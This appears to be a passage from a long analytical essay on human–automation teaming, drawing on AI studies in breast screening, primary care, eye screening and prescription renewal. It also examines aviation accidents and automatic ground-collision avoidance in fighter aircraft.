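A study at a Stockholm hospital comes closer to the missing comparison. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's findings in front of them, and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened if only some of the readers had taken part:

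| Initial readers | Flagged for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

One radiologist working with the AI found more cancers than two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls. The AI evidently made different errors from the radiologists, so it was a more useful second reader than another radiologist, as would be expected from Steyvers and colleagues' photograph experiment.

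The radiologist and AI together also found more cancers than the AI alone, but the rule for combining readers almost guaranteed this. When any reader's flag sends a mammogram to discussion, an additional reader cannot reduce the number of cancers flagged. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers and led to 680 more recalls of women without cancer, or about 45 for each additional cancer. Whether that is synergy depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. A recall usually means more imaging and some days of worry, so many women might accept the trade-off, but it is much less favourable than the number of cancers alone suggests.

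The same arithmetic weakens some favourable reports about AI as a second reader. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes past British screening data in which an AI and a human reader together detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader alone. A second human reader would also have raised the detection rate, so this comparison does not show that the AI was a better second reader than a human.

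"AI alone" in ScreenTrustCAD was partial automation. The AI would have cleared about 94% of mammograms without a human seeing them, but two radiologists examined the 3,162 that it flagged and dismissed nearly three quarters of them. Had the hospital recalled every woman the AI flagged, it would have recalled almost twice as many as it did with two radiologists. A stricter threshold would have reduced that number but probably missed some cancers, and the study did not test one. The result supports having AI clear most mammograms and people judge the rest.

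The discussions may also have been unfair to the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports an analysis of 54,991 women from the study:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
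| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists were much less willing to act on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague, although the women they recalled after a flag from the AI were far more likely to have cancer. This looks like algorithm aversion, but the flags they dismissed were not necessarily as good, because the radiologists may have acted only on the most convincing ones. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists leaned towards dismissing an AI flag when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious, and that the study therefore underestimates the AI's performance.

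Some of the dismissed women may have had cancer. Follow-up can show how many did, but it does not allow a fair comparison of the interval cancers each arrangement would have produced, because every woman's care depended on all three readers. That comparison needs separate groups of women, as in MASAI. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI in routine screening, according to an announcement by Lunit in Imaging Technology News (2024).

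### PRAIM and the mammograms nobody needs to read

Germany provides the largest body of evidence from everyday use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software, from the company Vara, tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the area in question and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

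The reported detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when humans used AI and 5.7 when they worked without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Their recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

PRAIM is observational, so its results, unlike MASAI's, depend on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, the AI group had a slightly higher cancer detection rate (6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0) and a considerably higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4). The groups differed in which radiologists had read the mammograms and in how many mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both. The adjustment was reasonable, but it more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. As a check, they applied the same method to a comparison in which AI could have made no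 difference, and estimated a difference of only 0.8%. The interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, however, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

PRAIM's counts of individual decisions give a clearer picture of what the AI and the radiologists each contributed. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of the women in the accepted cases had cancer. They accounted for 12% of all cancers in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Radiologists also overruled the AI's "normal" tag on 8,032 mammograms and sent them for further discussion. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer found for about every 94 women recalled without cancer.

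Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is a simulated form of delegation, like the learned rules of Dvijotham and colleagues. The calculation assumes that the radiologists found the cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram with a "normal" tag, against 67 seconds on the others. If they read the tagged mammograms less carefully, they may have overlooked some of those cancers too. PRAIM's published results do not include interval cancers, which would help show whether this happened.

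### A language model that checks clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried AI across a whole ordinary consultation rather than on one narrow task such as reading a mammogram. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. A tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the clinician's notes at set points during a visit and gave a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant it had found no problem, and yellow offered optional advice. After a red signal, the clinician had to open the warning before going on but could still reject it. The clinician therefore formed a view first, and the tool interrupted mainly when it found something wrong.

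The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Over time, these clinicians' first drafts also triggered fewer red signals, which suggests that they were learning from the warnings.

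The result is evidence of augmentation, since nobody measured what the model would have done alone. It also rests on clinical records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better to someone who reads only the notes. When staff later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cites likewise found better records but no fewer treatment failures. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so a real reduction in errors might improve health only slightly, but the evidence so far does not establish even a slight improvement. OpenAI staff also took part in the 2025 study, which is a reason to give more weight to trials by others.

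### Eye screening without a specialist

In screening for diabetic eye disease, a machine already makes the decision. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, the first device it had authorised to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, or reports that the photographs are not good enough.

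*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The reference standard was a specialist reading centre's assessment of more detailed images. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it gave a result for 96% of the patients. The trial tested the system alone, without comparing it with eye specialists examining the same patients in the usual way or with a doctor using the AI. It therefore shows that the system met a standard, but not whether adding a doctor would have improved or worsened the results.

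The main advantage of automation in diabetic eye screening may be higher attendance rather than greater accuracy. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran ACCESS, a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone in the group offered an AI eye examination during a diabetes clinic visit completed it. In the group referred to an eye specialist, only 22% had an examination within six months. Even a specialist who never made a mistake would find only about a fifth of the disease if only a fifth of the patients came. Laboratory comparisons of humans and machines don't measure this difference in attendance, because both read every case.

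Several safeguards remain. The system is for people with no existing diagnosis of retinopathy, and it rejects photographs it cannot read. Patients who test positive see a specialist, who examines them and decides on treatment, so a false positive results in an unnecessary visit. A false negative is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and the next annual screening is another chance to find it.

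### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The system asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew that class on its own.

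Doctronic supported its application with a comparison in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This figure measures agreement, which could include shared mistakes, and not how patients fared. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription.

The 250 reviews are a more relevant test, but they cannot rule out rare harm. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. A safe system would need continued checks on a sample of later renewals, and records of hospital admissions and side effects. It would also need a comparison with ordinary practice, because an audit of the AI's errors alone would not show that busy doctors approve many renewals quickly, or that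 some patients go without medicine because nobody renewed it in time.

### What makes a task suitable for automation

Eye screening and prescription renewal are much easier to test than open-ended diagnosis because each has a small set of possible answers, one of which is to hand the case to a person. Much of the relevant information is also available to the machine. A photograph of the retina shows most of the damage that matters for screening, and a renewal starts from a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. By contrast, a patient with unexplained breathlessness might have any of dozens of conditions, and the decisive fact may not have been recorded yet.

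The consequences of an error matter as much as its frequency. Automation is safer when someone can find and correct a mistake before it does lasting harm, as an annual eye examination often allows. Breast screening offers less protection because a woman whom the AI wrongly clears may not have another mammogram for two years, and her cancer may spread in the meantime.

Low-scoring mammograms are still a plausible candidate for full automation. In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists made more than 30,000 readings of mammograms scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers. However, AI's accuracy figures on such mammograms can sound better than they are. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 99.8% of the women whom a nearly identical version of Transpara cleared did not have cancer. Clearing every woman in a population like MASAI's without looking at her mammogram would be right about 99.2% of the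 time, so the number of cancers missed is a better guide.

A mammogram also doesn't show what the woman has noticed. Among MASAI participants with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were due to symptoms the women reported, such as a lump. Dembrower and colleagues say that any programme considering AI-only reading must take account of symptoms, medical history and earlier mammograms. A programme could partly meet this condition by letting the AI clear low-scoring mammograms but sending every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist.

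## Aviation accident investigations

After an airline crash, investigators can usually establish what the pilots and the automation each did, because flight recorders store control movements, the state of the automation and cockpit conversation. An investigation can describe a failure in far more detail than an experiment can, but it covers a single flight with both pilots and automation.

Four kinds of failure recur in the reports:

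- Poor monitoring: the crew overlook something that their instruments show, often because the automation has usually been right.
- Mode confusion: the crew misunderstand what the automation is doing or what it will do next. An autopilot or autothrottle has many modes, and some of them leave a task such as holding speed to the pilot.
- Sudden handover: the automation gives up a task without notice and the crew have to take over.
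- Faulty design: the machine acts on bad data, or hides something the crew need to know, even though it is working as its makers built it.

Most of the accidents also involved a stall or the threat of one. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

### Air France 447

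On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the 2012 final report by the French accident investigation agency, BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the aircraft's speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control then disconnected.

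| Time since disconnection | Automation and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Stall warning sounds briefly, twice | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | Messages report the loss of automatic functions | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon asks his colleague to descend |
| 31 seconds | Left-hand speed display recovers | The aircraft is still climbing, and has lost about 50 knots |
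| 46 seconds | Stall warning begins to sound continuously, for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | Stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Recording ends as the aircraft hits the ocean | |

The flight computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message on the displays identified the problem. The crew saw only the consequences, in a rapidly changing list of messages. The displays did not show the angle of attack either. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. BEA thinks that each reappearance made the guidance look trustworthy, and that the guidance may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

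The stall warning was even more misleading. The computers reject the angle of attack as invalid when the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without a valid angle. It therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose and the measurements became valid. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again.

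Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. BEA believes the pilot flying was worried about going too fast, because he had been taught that shaking of the aircraft could be a sign of excessive speed as well as of a stall. On the A330, shaking occurs only near a stall. The loss of speed data had also switched off the protection that normally prevents an Airbus pilot from stalling, and neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. BEA judged that recovery was probably already impossible when the captain returned, but in the first minute the corrections the second co-pilot was calling for would have been enough.

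The handover explains why Flight 447 was in danger, but not why its crew lost control when other crews facing the same failure had not. By November 2008, Air France had told its pilots of six cases in which airspeed readings failed at cruising altitude. In the incidents that the airline later identified to BEA, the nose stayed between 3 degrees below the horizon and 7 degrees above it, and nobody lost control. On Flight 447, the nose rose to 11 degrees within seconds of the handover. The earlier crews had not responded as designers expected either. BEA found that they repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. They survived partly because the fault was brief and the aircraft needed little correction.

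### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 crashed while approaching Amsterdam in poor visibility. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left altimeter read −8 feet, while the right one was correct.

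The autothrottle normally used the left altimeter, and the system had not detected that its reading was wrong. As the aircraft began its final descent, the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot was using the right altimeter and continued to follow the correct path to the runway. With too little thrust, it could do so only by raising the nose further and further, so for a time the aircraft stayed on a normal path while it lost the speed it needed to keep flying.

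The displays showed the crew that something was wrong. The word "RETARD" indicated the autothrottle's mode, and the captain's display showed the impossible height. At 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. The three pilots were still going through the landing checklist and did not react until 460 feet, when the control column shook to warn of an approaching stall.

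The first officer immediately pushed the column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, probably interrupting the first officer, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. Nobody applied full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet up, too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

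The crew's manuals contained no procedure for a faulty radio altimeter, and their training did not explain how it could affect the autothrottle. Since 2004, a pre-departure guide had included a warning not to use the autothrottle for landing if an altimeter was out of service, but it did not cover an altimeter that failed in flight. Boeing said this fault produced no clear alert on which to base a checklist and was too complex for one checklist to cover. That objection is reasonable, but without a checklist the crew had to work out the fault themselves or notice its effect on the speed.

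Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, notes in his case study that the same aircraft's autothrottle had entered this mode on two earlier flights, neither of which crashed. He adds that Boeing knew an altimeter fault could have this effect but expected the cockpit's other warnings to alert the crew.

### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The crash did not begin with a fault in the aircraft. The weather was good, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The crew were making a visual approach and were too high.

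*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, describes a sequence of mode changes. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set in the autopilot. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which in this mode switched the autothrottle to "HOLD", where it stays on but does not control speed.

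The pilot believed the autothrottle would still maintain his speed. His displays showed "HOLD", but he, the instructor beside him and the pilot observing them all missed the change. At first the aircraft was too high, which concealed the problem because a steep descent needs little thrust. As the descent became shallower, the aircraft slowed rapidly. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall just short of the runway at 106 knots, about 30 knots below its target speed. Three of the 307 people on board died.

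The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, failing to monitor speed adequately and abandoning the landing too late. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had inadequately described a complicated system, which made a mode error more likely. Christopher Hart, the agency's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (*NTSB*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). Over-reliance and misunderstanding call for different remedies. A pilot who understands the autothrottle but never checks the speed needs to monitor better, while one who checks regularly but believes a low speed will correct itself needs to understand the autothrottle more accurately.

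Both Asiana 214 and Turkish 1951 were training flights with a third pilot in the cockpit. In each case, three qualified pilots missed the falling airspeed. This fits Skitka and colleagues' finding that a second person does not necessarily reduce over-trust in automation.

### The 737 MAX crashes

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, automation counteracted the crews' attempts to correct it. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, and it relied on a single sensor.

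Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor, which triggered an automated flight-control function called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the captain used switches on his control column to bring it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The faulty sensor had also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, none of which showed that MCAS was moving the nose. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

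According to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. That crew stopped the movements by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, and flew on to their destination. But their written account of the defect was incomplete, and engineers did not correct the fault. The next crew therefore did not learn what had happened or how the previous crew had dealt with it. Euronews (2019) reports that the investigators attributed the crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

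Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. A sensor again gave a false angle of attack, and MCAS lowered the nose. This crew did switch off the stabiliser's electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the Lion Air crash. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the forces on the stabiliser probably made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

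Investigators disagreed about the causes of the accident. The Ethiopian investigation bureau (EAIB) named MCAS as the sole probable cause in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), according to Flightradar24. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, despite the MCAS inputs, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. The NTSB also called it misleading to say that crews lacked documentation, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months earlier. However, pilots had received instructions rather than formal training. The BEA agreed with the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but wanted a fuller account of the crew's performance.

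These views are largely compatible. A well-prepared crew might have saved the aircraft, as the crew on Lion Air's previous flight had done, but the design was still dangerous because it relied on pilots to do so while they dealt with several misleading alerts. US investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly to unexpected stabiliser movements, without testing how they would respond to all the alerts a failed sensor produces. Boeing's redesign made three changes to MCAS, none of which requires better pilots: it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and can never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

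### Human failures and design failures

All four kinds of failure appear in these accidents, usually in combination:

| Accident | Poor monitoring | Mode confusion | Sudden handover | Faulty design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Climb corrected too late and too little | Crew did not grasp that stall protection was gone | Yes | Stall warning stopped during the stall |
| Turkish 1951 | Falling speed missed | Autothrottle mode missed | Only at the stall warning | One unchecked altimeter could cut thrust |
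| Asiana 214 | Falling speed missed | Yes, the main cause | No | Complicated modes, poorly explained |
| 737 MAX crashes | Not the main problem | Crews knew little or nothing of MCAS | No, MCAS kept acting | One sensor could repeatedly lower the nose |

In most of these accidents, the makers knew that a sensor could fail and relied on the crew to notice and correct the consequences. Calling them all "human error" would hide that design assumption. BEA criticizes the whole safety model behind Flight 447 for this reliance, since it assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. If surprise prevents them from doing either, the aircraft has no other protection. Experiments on monitoring suggest that designers should expect some crews to miss a rare failure.

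The Turkish and Asiana pilots still bore some responsibility, because they could see their speed falling and holding a safe speed is one of the most basic tasks in flying. But their failures are not simply evidence for full automation, because the Turkish autothrottle would have cut the thrust whether or not anyone was in the cockpit. An autothrottle that compared the two altimeters would have prevented the Turkish accident with or without pilots.

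### Flights that crews saved

Crews have also rescued aircraft from faults like these. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three data units began sending false readings of the angle of attack. The flight computers accepted some of them and twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The sudden movements injured more than 100 people, many of whom were not wearing seat belts. The crew returned the aircraft to level flight, dealt with repeated false warnings, and landed at the nearest suitable airport.

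A similar failure occurred in 2005 on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth, when a software flaw let the flight computer use data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The crew had no instructions for such a case but regained control. On both flights, the pilots corrected the automation's error, as the designers of MCAS expected Lion Air's crew to do. However, the Qantas computers lowered the nose only briefly each time, while MCAS would lower it repeatedly until the pilots switched it off.

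The pilots and the automation both contributed to the survival of all 155 people on board US Airways Flight 1549 on 15 January 2009. The Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. The captain decided that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, which the NTSB concluded gave those on board the best chance of surviving. The autopilot could not make that decision, which required judging which places within reach were suitable for landing. But the aircraft's flight-envelope protection kept it from stalling as the captain raised the nose just above the water, and the NTSB judged that this had helped.

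The failures on Qantas Flight 32 were harder to diagnose. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The aircraft's computer displayed dozens of messages, each with its own checklist. The five pilots spent about 50 minutes working through them and judging whether each action still made sense on such a badly damaged aircraft. They then returned to Singapore, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt. The computer detected faults that the crew could not have seen, but its checklists covered separate failures, so the crew had to consider how the failures affected one another.

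The Qantas 32 crew had most of an hour, an aircraft they could still control and two more pilots than usual, while the Air France crew had about a minute. Qantas 32 shows what human judgement can add when there is time to use it, but given these different circumstances, the outcomes are not evidence that its crew was more capable.

### The 2013 review of flight-path management

In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a study of problems crews had with cockpit automation. A joint working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers updated it in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which draws on accident and incident reports from around the world, interviews with airlines and manufacturers, and audits in which observers sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

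The group counted how often certain problems appeared in the accident reports it reviewed. An accident could involve several of them:

| Problem identified | Share of accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in flying by hand | Over 60% |
| Pilots not involved enough in controlling the aircraft to take over | Over 50% |
| Reduced awareness of the situation | Over 50% |
| Wrong mode selected | 27% |
| Too much confidence in the automation | About 25% |
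| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

The group concluded that automation had contributed significantly to safety, but that pilots sometimes relied on it too much, were reluctant to intervene, and still became confused about its modes. Pilots who made errors in hand-flying often also had difficulty taking over from the automation and understood it poorly, as on Flight 447. The group also heard widespread concern that pilots were losing their flying skills, but few interviewees had direct evidence of this.

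Requiring crews to call out every mode change had only partly solved mode confusion, which sometimes occurred even when the callouts were correct. The observers found that crews avoided confusion by anticipating what a mode would do and discussing it beforehand, which went beyond standard procedures. Some airlines told the group that they had emphasised callouts so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going. Reading out "HOLD" would not have made an Asiana pilot safer if he did not know what the mode meant for his speed.

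The Turkish crew should have abandoned their landing at 1,000 feet because they had not completed their checklist. Continuing an approach that does not meet the required conditions was normal practice, although it looks reckless after a crash. On the ordinary flights that the observers watched, crews abandoned only 3% of such approaches. Another 87% ended in landings within all the usual limits, and the remaining 10% in safe landings that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. Abandoning the approach had its own problems, since 98% of the crews who did so exceeded a limit, for instance by flying too fast for the position of the wing flaps. A crew who had often continued without harm would have had little reason to expect a different result.

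The group made 18 recommendations. It said that pilots should have regular opportunities to fly by hand, and that training should test whether they can. Airlines' policies should make pilots responsible for the aircraft's path at all times and treat automation as one tool for managing that path, not as an end in itself. Designers should reduce the number and complexity of modes and help crews understand how systems revert or fail. The group also asked for guidance on malfunctions that no checklist covers, which were the main difficulty on Qantas 32.

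Later guidance has mostly developed these ideas. ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-10*, from an FAA advisory committee on airline training, took up the proposal for a policy on managing the flight path. In 2022 the FAA issued an advisory circular on the same subject, which covers hand-flying, monitoring and the use of automation together. Another ACT ARC recommendation warns that systems that calculate and present information instead of controlling the aircraft can make pilots less engaged, erode their skills, and make missing or outdated information hard to detect. The slides *Safety and Automation in Aviation* advise caution about describing automation as another crew member, because the description can create false expectations of how it will behave. For example, pilots might expect it to tell them when it stops controlling the speed, as a human co-pilot normally would.

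### The limits of accident reports

Investigators study flights that went wrong, so their reports can't show how often crews and automation succeed. Suppose a fault occurs on 1,000 flights, and crews handle it correctly on 998 and crash on the other two. Human error would appear in every accident involving the fault. The accident reports would be the same whether the automation alone would have crashed on 20 of the 1,000 flights, in which case the crews prevented 18 accidents, or on none, in which case they caused two.

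In the working group's figures, observers recorded malfunctions on 20% of ordinary flights, while investigators cited them in 15% of accidents. Comparing these percentages doesn't show how malfunctions affect the risk of an accident, because observers noted any malfunction that the crew had to deal with, while investigators cited only those they considered a factor in the accident. Malfunctions also appeared in more than half of the major incidents that the group reviewed. The group describes these as cases in which pilots successfully managed the risk, but nobody recorded how many would have ended safely without the pilots' help.

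Routine successes are recorded even less often. The group found that most safety data describe things that went wrong, and that very few sources record pilots preventing a problem. It also found that pilots reduce risk so regularly that the aviation system depends on it. Crews completed only one flight in ten exactly as they had programmed it, because weather, traffic or controllers' instructions changed. This shows that pilots often make adjustments, but not that every adjustment required a human. Automation's successes are just as hard to count, because an autopilot that corrects for a gust, or a protection that stops a pilot from banking too steeply, seldom produces a report.

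Reports also depend on what investigators choose to emphasise. The working group found considerable variation between agencies, and the dispute over Ethiopian 302 is a clear example. Different readers can also see opposite biases in the same report. Albright complains that the Dutch Safety Board treated the Turkish crew almost as bystanders, whereas Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times investigation that found the board had played down Boeing's part. The recorded sequence of events is usually firmer evidence than a report's list of causes.

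Most importantly for the comparison with full automation, investigators cannot observe the same flight without its pilots. They can sometimes repeat part of a flight in a simulator, but such tests compare one human decision with another. In simulations of the Hudson flight, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do ended in a crash. For Flight 447, BEA notes that the aircraft would have stayed almost level for a time if nobody had moved the nose up or down, though turbulence would soon have required a pilot to keep the wings level. This suggests that the pilot's nose-up commands were worse than no command, but not that the aircraft could have reached Paris by itself. Its autopilot had disconnected because it could not use the speed data. A pilotless airliner would have needed a different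 system, and nobody has observed that system's failures.

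## Automation that takes control from pilots, or replaces one

Automation that took control from pilots helped cause two 737 MAX crashes. Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown fighters with a system that also takes control, and it credits the system with saving about a dozen pilots. The fighter system is an example of machine intervention, in which the human flies and the machine acts only when a crash is imminent. The machine does the monitoring, which people do badly, so this reverses the arrangement that causes automation complacency.

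### The Air Force's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They can pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. The F-16 had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Weber reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) that such accidents account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

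The Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, Amy Burns of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Air Force Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The systems also tended to warn too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

An automatic system was working by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of misleading accident data. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the data left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. Once he added them, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

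The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works as follows on the F-16:

1. Prediction: before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up, and compares this path with the highest ground ahead.
2. Waiting: the system does nothing while the aircraft could still pull up in time. As the margin shrinks, two arrows move towards each other on the pilot's display, and a warning sounds.
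3. Recovery: when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. Return of control: once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.
5. Override: the pilot can end the recovery at any time, or pull harder than the autopilot does. The pilot can also switch the whole system off.

The system measures its margin in time because a height that is safe at one descent rate can be fatal at another. At 1,000 feet, an aircraft descending at 50 feet per second has 20 seconds before impact, while one descending at 500 feet per second has two seconds.

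To help set the margin, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. They would not leave themselves less than about 1.5 seconds to begin a recovery. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, say the system acts when 1.5 seconds remain. Burns puts it later, at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, which she says is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but enough time for a computer. On either account, the system acts no earlier than a typical pilot would.

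### False activations and trust

The designers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because the system can't save anyone if pilots switch it off.

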